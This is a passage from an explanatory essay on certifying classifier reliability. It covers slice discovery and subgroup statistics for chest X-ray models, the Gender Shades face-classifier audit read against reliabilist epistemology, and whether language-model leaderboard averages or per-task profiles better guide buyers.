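or zero if the formula gives a negative number. This is the case in which every missed patient belongs to the group. For example, suppose a detector finds 90% of collapsed lungs and 20% of them are untreated. It could be missing half of the untreated ones.

### Automated slice discovery

Slice discovery methods automate the search for groups with low accuracy. A slice is a group of cases that share some characteristic. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) sets out a procedure that many later methods adapt. It has four steps, counting the check on new data.

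First, a neural network turns each X-ray into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. Domino uses a network trained on images together with text, so phrases have embeddings in the same space.

Next, the method clusters the cases by features and errors together. Let z_i be the embedding of case i, y_i its true label and ŷ_i the model's prediction. Domino looks for slices S_j that make the following quantity as large as possible:

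Σ_i log Σ_j P(S_j) · P(z_i | S_j) · [P(y_i | S_j) · P(ŷ_i | S_j)]^γ

The weight γ sets how much the label and prediction count compared with the image. If γ is zero, the method groups X-rays by appearance alone. If γ is very large, it mainly separates right answers from wrong ones, which is how Beebe's rule failed. Bissoto and colleagues found that raising γ widened the differences in accuracy between groups before the groups lost coherence, and they chose a value just below the point where that happened. They also left the true labels out of the formula so software could assign a new X-ray to a group before anyone had diagnosed it.

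The third step is to describe each cluster. Domino searches for the phrases whose embeddings best match the cluster's. In *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) instead looked for words that were more common in the records of misclassified patients than in those of correctly classified ones. For a model they had deliberately trained to associate medical devices with healthy lungs, the words included "tube" and "line".

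A description can fit the cluster and still be wrong about the cause of the drop in accuracy. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) compares X-rays from different machines, but the images from one machine also have an "R" in the corner. If a model behaves differently on those images, it could be responding to the machine's image quality or to the letter.

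The last step is to confirm the slice on new data. The auditor fixes the rule for membership, applies it to cases not used in the search and checks whether accuracy is still low. Some methods cluster only the errors, such as the one introduced in *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026). They find what the failures have in common, but to get a reliability figure at this step, the auditor must also collect the correct answers that fit the same description. Konforti and colleagues warn that some slices are noise, so they rank slices by how similar the cases are and how consistently the model makes the same mistake on them.

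Researchers test a slice discovery method by planting a failure and checking whether the method finds it. Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 such tests from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Their method, Domino, found the planted slice in 36% of the tests, while earlier methods found it in at most 23%. Domino gave the slice exactly the right name in 35%. An auditor who runs such a search and finds nothing therefore has only weak evidence that the model has no failing slices.

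Liu and colleagues trained chest X-ray models with three kinds of planted failure. They took the ten cases that a method placed most confidently in a slice and counted how many had the planted characteristic. They compared this share with how common the characteristic was among all the model's errors. The ranges cover seven combinations of images, reports and other records.

| Planted failure | Share in the top ten | Share among all errors |
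|---|---|---|
| Devices associated with healthy lungs | 54–64% | 47% |
| Too few side views in training | 62–91% | 30% |
| Wrong labels on some front views | 36–74% | 67% |

The method did well on side views, especially when it had access to records that state the view. In the device test, which most resembles the drain case, it did only modestly better than the full list of errors. With wrong labels, four of the seven combinations did worse than the full list.

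These results are also somewhat optimistic, because both teams scored the slice that best matched the planted one. Liu and colleagues allowed up to five slices per run, and a real auditor would not know which of them to look at. *HiBug2* (2025) notes that real error slices have no ground truth to check against and that the field has no standard evaluation. *GH-ESD* (2025) adds that existing benchmarks mostly test simplified associations in whole images.

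A method can also miss a slice because of how it represents the cases. In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) argue that neural networks learn to ignore details such as noise and sharpness, so clusters of embeddings may not reveal failures that those details cause. They grouped X-rays by the balance of coarse and fine detail instead. The AUC varied more between their groups than between random groups of the same sizes with the same mix of sick and healthy patients, sometimes nearly twice as much. It also varied between the random groups, because any division of a test set will produce some differences by chance.

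### What dividing costs

Chance matters more as cells get smaller. If a model gets k of n cases right, let p̂ = k/n. The Wilson interval, a standard 95% interval for the true accuracy, is

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

If a model gets 9,000 of 10,000 cases right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is 90% plus or minus about 0.6 percentage points. If it gets 45 of 50 right, the interval runs from about 79% to 96%. A certifier who requires 85% accuracy could approve the model on the first result, but couldn't tell from the second whether it meets the requirement.

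For sensitivity, n counts only the patients who have the disease. Walston and colleagues consider tuberculosis detectors with a sensitivity of about 90%. Measuring that sensitivity to within 5 percentage points takes 139 patients with tuberculosis. If 10% of the people tested have the disease, a test set needs about 1,400 people of each sex. Walston and colleagues estimate that 14 of 21 datasets may be too small to compare the sexes.

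Even a very large study can have too few cases of disease to measure accuracy precisely in each subgroup. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) started with 50,000 women, but only 723 of those it analysed had cancer. It divided the results into 29 subgroups, 25 of which had fewer than 300 women with cancer. For one make of X-ray machine, replacing the second human reader with AI appeared to lower sensitivity by 5.7 points, but that estimate was based on 35 women, and its interval ran from a fall of 14.3 points to no change.

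Searching many groups also produces false alarms. If a model is equally accurate in 100 groups and an auditor tests each one for a difference at the 5% significance level, about five will look different by chance. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. Warren and colleagues did not adjust for multiple comparisons, so with 29 subgroups they could expect one or two false alarms.

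The simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 100 groups, each test uses a level of 0.05%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. But a difference must then be about 1.8 times as large to count as significant, so the auditor will miss more real failures.

Held-out confirmation, which means retesting the worst groups on new data, is often a better solution. If a model's true accuracy is 90% in each of 100 groups of 50 X-rays, the worst group will typically have about 11 errors, so the model will look 78% accurate there. If the auditor collects 50 new X-rays for that group, the model will on average get 45 right, and the apparent failure will probably disappear, whereas a real failure would usually persist. The auditor needs to retest only the few groups that looked worst in the search, so the correction for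 multiple tests is much smaller.

Data set aside for confirmation cannot be used in the search, and halving a sample makes its intervals about 40% wider. If the new X-rays come from the same hospital as the old ones, they also cannot show whether the slice exists at other hospitals.

Partial pooling uses all the cells to improve the estimate for each one. It draws the figure for a small cell towards the overall mean and leaves the figure for a large cell almost unchanged. In a simple version, the estimate for a cell is

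B × (accuracy observed in the cell) + (1 − B) × (overall accuracy)

where B = τ²/(τ² + s²). Here s² is the variance that chance produces in a cell of that size, and τ² is the variance of the true accuracies between cells. Statisticians estimate τ² from how much the observed results vary beyond what chance would produce.

Suppose overall accuracy is 90%, true accuracies vary between cells with a standard deviation of 5 points, and a model gets 39 of 50 cases (78%) right in one cell. Chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 4.2 points in a cell of 50, so B, the weight on the cell's own accuracy, is about 0.58 and the pooled estimate is 83%. With 3,900 correct out of 5,000, B is over 0.99 and the estimate stays at about 78%. If the true accuracies had a standard deviation of only 1 point, the estimate for the cell of 50 would be about 89%.

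Partial pooling makes estimates more accurate on average across many cells, but it can hide a real failure in a small one. It treats the cells as interchangeable before anyone sees the results. That assumption doesn't suit untreated collapsed lungs, because doctors have a specific reason to expect the model to do worse on them. Pulling their estimate towards an average dominated by treated patients would repeat part of the original mistake. A certifier can avoid this by pooling only similar cells and publishing each cell's own result and sample size alongside the pooled estimate.

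### Multicalibration

Multicalibration, the standard that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues set out in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, does not require choosing one partition, because the groups it is applied to can overlap.

Let p(x) be the probability that a model gives for case x, and let y be 1 if the patient has the condition and 0 if not. Let 𝒢 be the family of groups. The model is multicalibrated to within α if, for every group G in 𝒢 and every probability v that the model gives often enough within G,

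|E[y | x is in G and p(x) = v] − v| ≤ α

Suppose a model gives many X-rays a 30% probability of a collapsed lung, and half of them show a drain. The lung has collapsed in 50% of the cases with a drain and 10% of those without. Across all these X-rays the rate is 30%, so the model is calibrated overall. But if 𝒢 includes X-rays with drains and X-rays without drains as separate groups, the model is not multicalibrated, because its prediction is off by 20 percentage points in each.

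An algorithm can correct this by repeatedly finding a group in which a stated probability differs from the observed rate and shifting those predictions by the difference. In the example, it would change 30% to 50% for X-rays with a drain and to 10% for those without. Each correction reduces the model's average squared error, which cannot fall below zero, so the process eventually stops.

Multicalibration takes more data than estimating a single average. To estimate an average to within ε, a tester needs a number of cases proportional to 1/ε². For multicalibration, the number grows roughly as 1/ε³, according to *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026). Reducing the permitted error from 5 points to 1 therefore takes about 125 times as much data, compared with 25 times for an average. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves its lower bound on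 the data needed for families with very few groups, so a certifier cannot avoid this requirement just by testing fewer groups.

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) shows that just estimating how far a finished model is from multicalibration requires a number of cases that grows at least as fast as 1/ε², even with unlimited computing power.

One advantage for a certifier is that a case in two overlapping cells no longer has two competing reliability figures. The model gives the case one probability, and its probabilities have to be approximately right on average in both cells. However, a model can meet this standard and still be bad at telling patients apart. If 10% of patients without a drain have a collapsed lung, a model that gives all of them a 10% probability is calibrated for that group but does not help a doctor find the sick ones. Conversely, Sourget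 and colleagues found that two of their models ranked X-rays acceptably but were poorly calibrated, giving nearly all of them a probability of about 50%. A certifier therefore needs to measure accuracy as well as calibration for each important group.

Someone also has to choose the family 𝒢. A family built from the labels in CXR14 would have left out drains, because the labels do not mention them. A family built from the images could include drains, but only if the chosen representation distinguishes X-rays with a drain from those without one.

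## Face classifiers: measuring reliability on similar cases

Beebe's rule and the X-ray audits both sort cases into groups and give each group a reliability figure. An assessor can instead start from one case and compute reliability over the other cases that resemble it. Each case then gets its own figure, and the assessor doesn't have to divide the cases into groups. In *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, Buijsman (2023) proposes this for process reliabilism in general. One of his main examples is software that infers a person's gender from a photograph of their face.

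### The Gender Shades audit

In 2018 the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells Face++. Existing test sets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned faces, so they assembled a more balanced one from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They sorted the faces by gender and by skin type, using a six-point scale from dermatology, and found these accuracies:

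| Classifier | All faces | Lighter-skinned men | Darker-skinned women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 93.7% | 100% | 79.2% |
| Face++ | 90.0% | 99.2% | 65.5% |
| IBM | 87.9% | 99.7% | 65.3% |

A random guess at gender would be right half the time. IBM's classifier was 34.4 percentage points less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. Dividing the faces by gender or skin type alone would have shown less of the problem, because the classifier correctly classified 79.7% of all women and 77.6% of all darker-skinned people.

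The companies have since changed these products. When Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji published a repeat audit in 2019, accuracy for darker-skinned women had risen to 98.5% for Microsoft, 95.9% for Face++ and 83.0% for IBM. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) still found gaps in other kinds of face software. Later in 2019 it reported on 189 face-recognition algorithms, which judge whether two photographs show the same person. The rate of false matches often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to 100, while the rate of missed matches varied much less. In 2024 NIST tested six programs that estimate a person's age and found that error rates were almost always higher for women's faces than for men's.

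### Counting all possible inputs

Buijsman considers a user who cannot see an image and believes whatever a classifier reports about it, for instance that it contains a dog. The developer has tested the classifier and found it more than 90% accurate, but only on a tiny share of the inputs it could receive. Reliabilists have usually assumed that every token of a process type counts towards its reliability. Buijsman argues that, on this assumption, almost no machine-learning model is reliable.

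Most possible grids of pixels are meaningless, and classifiers usually have no way to answer "I don't know". Small changes to a real photograph can make a classifier mistake a yellow bus for an ostrich. Unaltered objects in unusual positions cause errors too. In one experiment that Buijsman cites, a model recognised vehicles perfectly in their typical positions but misclassified them in 97% of possible poses, and took an overturned school bus for a snowplough. Models can also fail when the world changes. Some that had accurately predicted demand for products failed when the COVID-19 pandemic began and people suddenly bought far more hand gel and face masks.

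Yet people seem to get justified beliefs from such models. A simple model can predict the prices of houses like those in its training data better than people can, even though it does worse than they do on other houses. Buijsman concludes that justification must depend on a model's reliability over only some of its possible inputs.

A reliabilist could reply that if reliability means the share of correct outputs in actual use, random pixels hardly matter, because hardly anyone asks a classifier to identify them. The face classifiers' errors are harder to dismiss because they involve ordinary people. Suppose a classifier must be right at least 85% of the time for its labels to be justified. IBM's classifier meets that threshold on the parliamentary faces as a whole, so a reliabilist who counts all of them must treat its label for a darker-skinned woman as justified, although it mislabels about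 a third of such women. If most of the people it was used on were darker-skinned women, it would fall below the threshold, and its labels for lighter-skinned men would count as unjustified although they are nearly always right.

### Narrowing the type instead

Buijsman accepts that, in principle, we could leave the range alone and choose a narrower type, such as "believing this classifier about a lighter-skinned man". However, Buijsman argues that the leading rules for choosing types do not produce types like that one.

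Juan Comesaña's 2006 solution defines the type by the evidence behind a belief. A person is justified in believing that p if the person has evidence E, bases the belief on E, and "producing a belief that p based on evidence E" is a reliable type. For Smith's belief about the maple, E is what Smith sees through the window. The day of the week isn't part of the type, because he doesn't base his belief on it. Comesaña doesn't explain in general what basing a belief on evidence means, but thinks reliabilists may use the notion because their rivals do.

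For a user who sees only the classifier's output, E is that the classifier has output "woman". E is the same whoever is in the photograph, so the type covers every face the classifier labels "woman". Buijsman's point depends on the user having no other information. Someone who can see the photograph and has read the audit could base a belief on both the label and the person's skin colour, and Comesaña's rule would then give a narrower type.

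Comesaña's rule also has trouble with beliefs that could not be false. In Lyons's example of the person who multiplies by adding, the type is "believing that 2 × 2 is 4 because adding gives 4". Every belief of that type is true, so the type counts as perfectly reliable.

Lyons's own method of typing by algorithm and processing conditions also gives one broad type, since the software and the user follow the same steps for every face. Beebe's rule would separate the faces, but it keeps dividing until each type contains only right answers or only wrong ones.

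### How people describe belief-forming processes

Erik Olsson, who helped prove that Beebe's rule collapses, and his colleague Martin Jönsson use ordinary descriptions to identify the relevant type. In *The Generality Problem Naturalized*, Olsson (2011) interprets Conee and Feldman as making an experimentally testable prediction. Conee and Feldman think people agree on the type of a process only when someone has mentioned a type in the conversation, so without such a hint, people should disagree about whether the process is reliable.

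Olsson suggested showing two groups of people roughly twenty everyday episodes in which someone forms a belief. One group would judge whether each belief was justified, and the other whether the person had acquired it reliably. On his reading, Conee and Feldman should expect agreement in the first group and disagreement in the second. He expected agreement within each group and between the two.

Olsson's reason comes from the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's research on categories. People who see a kitchen chair tend to call it a "chair" rather than "furniture" or a "kitchen chair". In one of Rosch's studies, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, at least 530 of 540 answers used the same middle-level word. Broad categories take less effort to use but carry less information than narrow ones, and "chair" is the broadest of the three that still lets people infer much about the object,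 such as that it has a seat and legs. Olsson (2016), in *A Naturalistic Approach to the Generality Problem*, argues that people likewise choose "seeing" over "perceiving" or "seeing clearly".

Jönsson (2013) tested the idea in three experiments, reported in *A Reliabilism Built on Cognitive Convergence*. In two of them, participants watched film clips of someone coming to believe something and described in their own words how the person had done so. Most people used the same verb for a given clip, such as "seeing" or "hearing", and for some clips everyone did. In the third experiment, participants' judgments about the reliability of these belief-forming processes correlated very strongly with judgments of whether the resulting beliefs were justified and whether they were knowledge.

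These results count against the prediction that Olsson attributes to Conee and Feldman, but they give less support to Olsson's own explanation. *Linguistic Convergence in Verbs for Belief-forming Processes* (Jönsson, 2015) found that the verbs do not form a neat hierarchy like furniture, chair and kitchen chair, and that people do not associate many features with each verb. Something other than Rosch's balance between effort and information may therefore produce the agreement. According to Olsson's *Reliabilism* (2016), Goldman adopted Jönsson and Olsson's solution in 2014.

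Buijsman expects people to describe the user of a face classifier as believing something "because the AI says so", without mentioning the kind of face. This seems likely because Jönsson's participants rarely mentioned specific conditions, but the experiments used everyday scenarios and did not test this prediction.

Olsson's account can produce narrower types than Buijsman suggests, because Olsson revised it to answer an objection from Goldman. Suppose John sees Susan, who is partly hidden. Seeing is generally reliable, seeing a partly hidden person is not, and seeing a partly hidden person whose face is in view is. Under Olsson's revised rule, one finds the narrowest category under discussion, checks whether it is reliable, and then chooses the broadest category for which the answer is the same. The type is therefore "seeing" if Susan's face is in view and "seeing a partly hidden person"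 if it is hidden.

Suppose people discussing IBM's classifier distinguish only two categories, "believing this classifier" and "believing this classifier about a darker-skinned woman". With a threshold of 85%, the revised rule puts the classifier's label for a lighter-skinned man in the first category and its label for a darker-skinned woman in the second. But the rule separates these labels only if somebody has already thought of the second category.

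Agreement about types is therefore a poor basis for certification. Jönsson defines a belief's justification relative to the person judging it, using that person's own estimate of reliability. Someone who had never heard of the *Gender Shades* results could rate a label for a darker-skinned woman as highly as any other. Olsson himself notes that describing how people classify processes does not identify the correct type when they disagree.

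Buijsman doubts that anyone can find a principled way to admit some statistically relevant factors, such as skin type, while excluding those that make Beebe's rule collapse. A certifier can instead use a stated list of permitted factors. If the list includes skin type and gender, the certifier can either narrow the type to "this classifier on darker-skinned women" or keep the broad type and count only darker-skinned women. The reliability figure is the same either way, because both methods count the same faces.

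### Similar content and similar input

Buijsman's own range changes from case to case, and he limits it in two ways. First, it includes only cases in which the output has, or should have had, similar content. If a classifier labels a face "woman", the range covers other faces that it labels "woman", rightly or wrongly, and women whom it labels "man". He sets this limit because a model can be much better at some contents than at others. Image classifiers, for example, are good at recognising teapots and hammers but bad at screens and printers.

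The range also includes only inputs close to the actual one. As an example of how to measure closeness, Buijsman gives a distance function from research on explaining automated decisions:

d(x, x′) = Σ_k |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

Here x_k is the value of feature k for case x. MAD_k is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of that feature's values from their median. Dividing by it stops features with large values from dominating the sum. If the MAD is 10 years for age and $20,000 for income, two loan applicants who differ by 5 years and $30,000 are at a distance of 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. Buijsman adds that only plausible changes count, so the range for a face excludes the same face with a third eye.

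Buijsman also requires that success within the range not be accidental. An AI system's training can explain its success. For example, a classifier trained mainly on white men's faces is accurate on such faces because of that training. Buijsman considers the philosopher Peter Graham's view that reliability in normal conditions is what counts, but points out that the faces these classifiers fail on are normal.

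IBM's 2018 classifier can correctly label both a lighter-skinned man's face and a darker-skinned woman's face. On Buijsman's view, the range of similar cases for the man consists mainly of other white men's faces, on which the classifier is highly accurate, so the belief that he is a man is justified, but the range for the woman consists of faces on which the classifier is much less accurate.

The exact figures depend on which faces count as similar. Suppose that all faces in the same skin group do, and that each group has equal numbers of men and women. The audit found that IBM's classifier was right about 92.9% of lighter-skinned women and 88.0% of darker-skinned men, which gives these results:

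| Cases counted within the skin group | Lighter-skinned man, labelled "man" | Darker-skinned woman, labelled "woman" |
|---|---|---|
| People of the same gender | 99.7% | 65.3% |
| Faces with the same label | 93.4% | 84.5% |
| Faces that have or should have that label | 93.1% | 58.3% |

The last row follows Buijsman's content rule. For every 100 darker-skinned women and 100 darker-skinned men, the classifier labels about 65 of the women and 12 of the men "woman". The range contains all 100 women and those 12 men, and the classifier labels about 65 of these 112 people correctly.

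A user who receives the label "woman" and knows only the person's skin group needs the middle row. Using the first row requires already knowing the person's gender. The last row includes women whom the classifier labelled "man". Those misses don't make the label "woman" less likely to be correct, but they do affect the label "man", which is right for only about 72% of the darker-skinned faces that receive it. A certifier who wants to know how well the classifier recognises darker-skinned women needs to count the misses, so it makes sense to report both figures.

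### Who decides what is similar

A distance function needs a list of features and a weight for each, and Buijsman does not specify either for faces. With a reliability threshold of 85%, these choices can determine whether the classifier passes. A measure that gives most weight to skin colour and facial features might compare the darker-skinned woman mainly with other darker-skinned women, of whom IBM's classifier got only 65.3% right. If the measure is based on lighting and head position instead, it might compare her with a cross-section of all the parliamentarians, of whom the classifier got 87.9% right.

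The generality problem therefore returns. Conee and Feldman asked which of a token's endless properties determine its type, and an assessor must decide which of them belong in the distance function. If the function gives heavy weight to "behind a solid object", Smith's view of the maple through a window pane counts as similar to a view blocked by a brick wall.

Buijsman rules out some abuses by requiring that the range have some minimum size and that nobody choose it because the process succeeds there. These conditions exclude the single question 2 × 2 in Lyons's example, and so does the content rule. Among pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 9, five have a sum of 4 and three have a product of 4. Only (2, 2) has both, so the range for the answer "4" contains seven pairs, and the person who adds is right about one of them (14%).

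Buijsman says only that the range should be reasonably large but not too large. Some young birds recognise a parent by a red spot on its beak. A very wide range would include cardboard cut-outs in a laboratory and make the birds' method look unreliable, so he prefers smaller, plausible changes, such as a slightly different beak. But which changes are plausible often depends on where people use a system. An overturned bus is a much more plausible input for a camera that detects accidents than for one that counts vehicles at a depot. Buijsman wanted to define similarity without considering how people use the process, so it is hard to see how he can judge which changes are plausible.

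A small range also contains few cases. The *Gender Shades* test set contains about 270 darker-skinned women. If an assessor takes the 20 faces most similar to one of them and the classifier gets 13 right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 43% to 82%.

For certification, this approach has a practical advantage over fixed groups because software can compute the distance between a new photograph and the test photographs before anyone knows the right answer. The distance measure must not use the person's true gender. The software could then withhold a label when too few test faces are similar, or when the classifier did badly on the similar ones. A certifier would still have to choose the features, weights and minimum number of cases before seeing the results. Repeating the calculation with several reasonable measures would show which verdicts depend on the choice of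 measure. The lighter-skinned man's label passes the 85% threshold on both measures above, while the darker-skinned woman's passes on only one.

### The fake-barn cases

In 2006 the philosophers David Henderson and Terry Horgan used a pair of cases to argue against judging reliability locally. Both are set in a region full of barn facades, where all the yellow buildings, and only those, are real barns. Athena has long experience of barns and recognises them well elsewhere. In this region she mistakes many facades for barns, but her beliefs still seem justified. Fortuna saw her first barn yesterday, a yellow one, and now believes that every yellow building is a barn. She is always right in this region, but her beliefs seem unjustified. Henderson and Horgan conclude that a process must be reliable across a wide range of possible worlds to produce justified beliefs.

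Buijsman replies that Fortuna succeeds by luck, so she fails the requirement that success not be accidental. She probably also fails on similar inputs. His range consists of similar inputs, wherever they are, and that includes barns of other colours. Fortuna recognises only yellow barns, so she would miss most of the barns in the range.

Athena's case is harder for Buijsman. If the region is small, her range also includes many real barns from elsewhere, and her beliefs remain justified. They are not justified if the region is large and varied enough to fill the range. Buijsman accepts this result and adds that Athena may not be to blame for her mistakes. A certifier should be stricter with a barn classifier like Athena. Its good record elsewhere does not justify relying on it in a region where most of the buildings it labels "barn" are facades, even if that region is small.

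Fortuna's case exposes a gap in the requirement about accidents. Suppose a company trains a barn classifier only on photographs from this region, and it learns to label yellow buildings as barns. Its success there results from its training, so by Buijsman's standard it seems to be no accident, even though the classifier uses the same rule as Fortuna. The X-ray models that relied on chest drains had learned a similar shortcut. Buijsman leaves a full account of accidental success to later work. A certifier can test for the colour shortcut by changing the colour of the barns in the test photographs, but must first suspect that colour matters.

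## Language-model benchmarks: one average score or a profile by task

A gender classifier does one job, but people use the same language model to write software, summarise contracts and answer medical questions. Developers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A leaderboard averages each model's scores on several benchmarks and ranks the models by that average. A profile instead gives a separate score for each kind of task.

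### How a leaderboard average is built

Whoever builds a leaderboard chooses the subjects (the models to test), the items (the questions or tasks) and the weights. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains these choices for version 5.0.1 of the testing company's Intelligence Index, which has nine benchmarks in four equally weighted categories:

| Category | Benchmark | Items | Weight |
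|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 91 | 15% |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench | 657 | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | 100 | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode | 132 | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench | 66 | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 | 15% |
| Science | CritPt (hard problems) | 40 | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | 3,000 | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | 10% |

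A benchmark's weight in the index does not depend on its number of items. HLE-Diamond, a set of knowledge and reasoning questions, and CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, each count for 10%. CritPt has fewer items, so one CritPt problem affects the total 25 times as much as one HLE-Diamond question.

Some of the index's components do not measure a share of correct outputs, so the index is not strictly a reliability figure. AA-Briefcase, for example, uses tasks from long business projects. AI judges check each model's work against a list of criteria and compare it with other models' work. Artificial Analysis turns the results into an Elo rating, as used in chess, and converts that into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula (Elo − 500)/2000. A model rated 1,500 gets 0.5, but this does not mean that half its work was correct.

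The average can also differ by several points from every score that goes into it. Sebastian Raschka's gallery of language-model designs lists Mistral Large 4 with an overall score of 26.0. Its category scores are 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general questions.

### When the lower-ranked model is the better choice

Suppose two models have the following scores, and treat each score as the percentage of tasks the model completes correctly:

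| | Knowledge work | Coding | Science | General | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| Model B | 60 | 40 | 30 | 50 | 45 |

Model A has the higher average, but a law firm whose requests are 60% knowledge work and 40% general questions should expect A to get 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 40 = 46% right and B to get 56%. Coding and science make up half of the index. A is better for a user only when they make up more than a third of that user's work, assuming an even split between coding and science and between the other two categories.

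If one model does at least as well as another on every benchmark, no choice of weights can reverse their ranking. Sometimes, though, each of two leading models does better on different benchmarks. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 the same score, 53, on an earlier version of the index. Claude Fable 5.1 did better on AA-Briefcase and the coding benchmark SciCode, while GPT-6 Astra did better on Terminal-Bench and AutomationBench. On GDP.pdf, which tests models with questions about long professional documents, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 33.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 26.2% for Claude Fable 5.1. The tied total does not show this difference, which gives someone who mostly needs a model to read long documents a reason to prefer GPT-6 Astra.

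The company also publishes indexes for several professions, which use mostly the same benchmarks, weighted differently. According to Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology*, the Legal Index gives 30% of its weight to knowledge of the law, 25% to AA-Briefcase and 15% to avoiding invented cases and statutes. It gives no weight to the coding and science benchmarks, which make up half of the general index.

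Averages are even less suitable where one serious weakness could rule a product out. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry association MLCommons, tests how chatbots respond to prompts designed to elicit dangerous or illegal content. It reports an overall grade, from Poor to Excellent, and a grade for each of 12 hazards (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILUMINATE*, 2025). A company that wants a chatbot for teenagers can check the self-harm grade even if the overall grade is good.

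### The case for one number

Models A and B have very different strengths. If a model that is good at one kind of task is usually good at the others too, reversals like theirs will be less common and an average will be a good guide to most uses. *AI Cartography* (2026) sets out the simplest statistical model of this kind:

y_ij = λ_j g_i + ε_ij

Here y_ij is model i's score on item j, g_i is the model's general ability, λ_j is how strongly the score on item j depends on that ability, and ε_ij is whatever else affects the score. At the other extreme, each benchmark measures a separate ability, uncorrelated with the others.

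The evidence supports one average score much more than a profile by task. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that all 28 pairwise correlations among eight benchmarks were positive, with a mean of 0.82. On five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and science, a single factor explained 90% of the variation in the scores of 19 models. If the five had been unrelated, that factor would have explained 20%. In tests of human intelligence, the first factor typically explains 40–60%. The five benchmarks also contributed almost equally to the factor, so a plain average of standardised scores would rank the models in nearly the same order.

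In larger samples of models, a single factor explains less of the variation, but still most of it. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed results from Artificial Analysis for 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75% of the variation. Krakauer cites a 2024 analysis by Ilić and Gignac that found 66% for 591 models. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), the share is almost 70%, although up to three factors explained more variation than would be expected in random data.

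An average is also based on more data than any of its parts. Suppose a model solves half the items in every benchmark of the Intelligence Index, and treat each item as a single right-or-wrong question. The 95% margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points for the whole index but 9.4 points for the science category, which has only 110 tasks. Someone comparing two models on science alone could easily mistake a chance difference in scores for a difference in ability. Even the index is less precise than its 5,156 items suggest, because the smallest benchmarks get much of the weight. If every item had equal weight, the margin would be 1.4 points.

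A common average also makes it harder for a vendor to mislead buyers. Artificial Analysis runs every model itself under standard conditions and fixes the weights for each version, so a vendor cannot leave out the benchmarks on which its model did badly. The publisher chooses the benchmarks and weights instead, and can change them between versions. Coding's weight rose from 20% in version 4.3 to 25% in version 5.0, and the benchmarks changed as well. Because a model can move up or down without having changed, Raschka records the version with each score.

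### What a general factor leaves out

Factor analysis explains why some models score higher than others, but not why one model does better on some tasks than on others, which a certifier needs to know. Suppose three models score 90%, 80% and 70% on an easy benchmark and 30%, 20% and 10% on a hard one. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, and one factor explains all the differences between the models. But the best model's average of 60% is 30 points too low for the easy tasks and 30 points too high for the hard ones. The general factor supports using an average to rank models, but not to estimate a model's reliability on each task.

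Even for ranking, two benchmarks with a correlation of 0.82 will disagree about which model is better in many pairs. If scores are roughly normally distributed, two benchmarks with a correlation of r rank a random pair of models in opposite orders with probability arccos(r)/π, which is about 19% for r = 0.82. The risk is higher for a buyer choosing between leading models, because their general ability is similar and the remaining differences decide which is better for a task.

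Some of the correlation may also exist only because models have improved over time. Krakauer points out that later models do better than early ones at everything, so scores would rise together even if the skills behind them had little in common. When he grouped models by release date, one factor explained 92% of the variation in scores on four benchmarks for models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% for those released after September 2024, when companies began to release models specialised in reasoning.

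The second figure comes from four models, and Krakauer treats it as provisional. With so few models, a first factor would typically explain around 60% even if the four benchmarks were unrelated, so the result can't show whether the general factor has weakened. The 75% found across 156 models is better evidence that it remains strong. But scores on some pairs of benchmarks can still be only weakly related. Krakauer found a correlation of only 0.04 between a coding benchmark and a difficult test of general knowledge. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also found a general factor, but once that factor was accounted for, models that did well on a common-sense benchmark tended to do worse on one that tests whether answers are truthful.

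Ranking and certification also call for different tests. A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score close to 100%, so it no longer separates them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites research that found signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks. A saturated benchmark is useless for ranking models, but a score of 99% may reassure a certifier who wants to know whether a model can be trusted with similar tasks.

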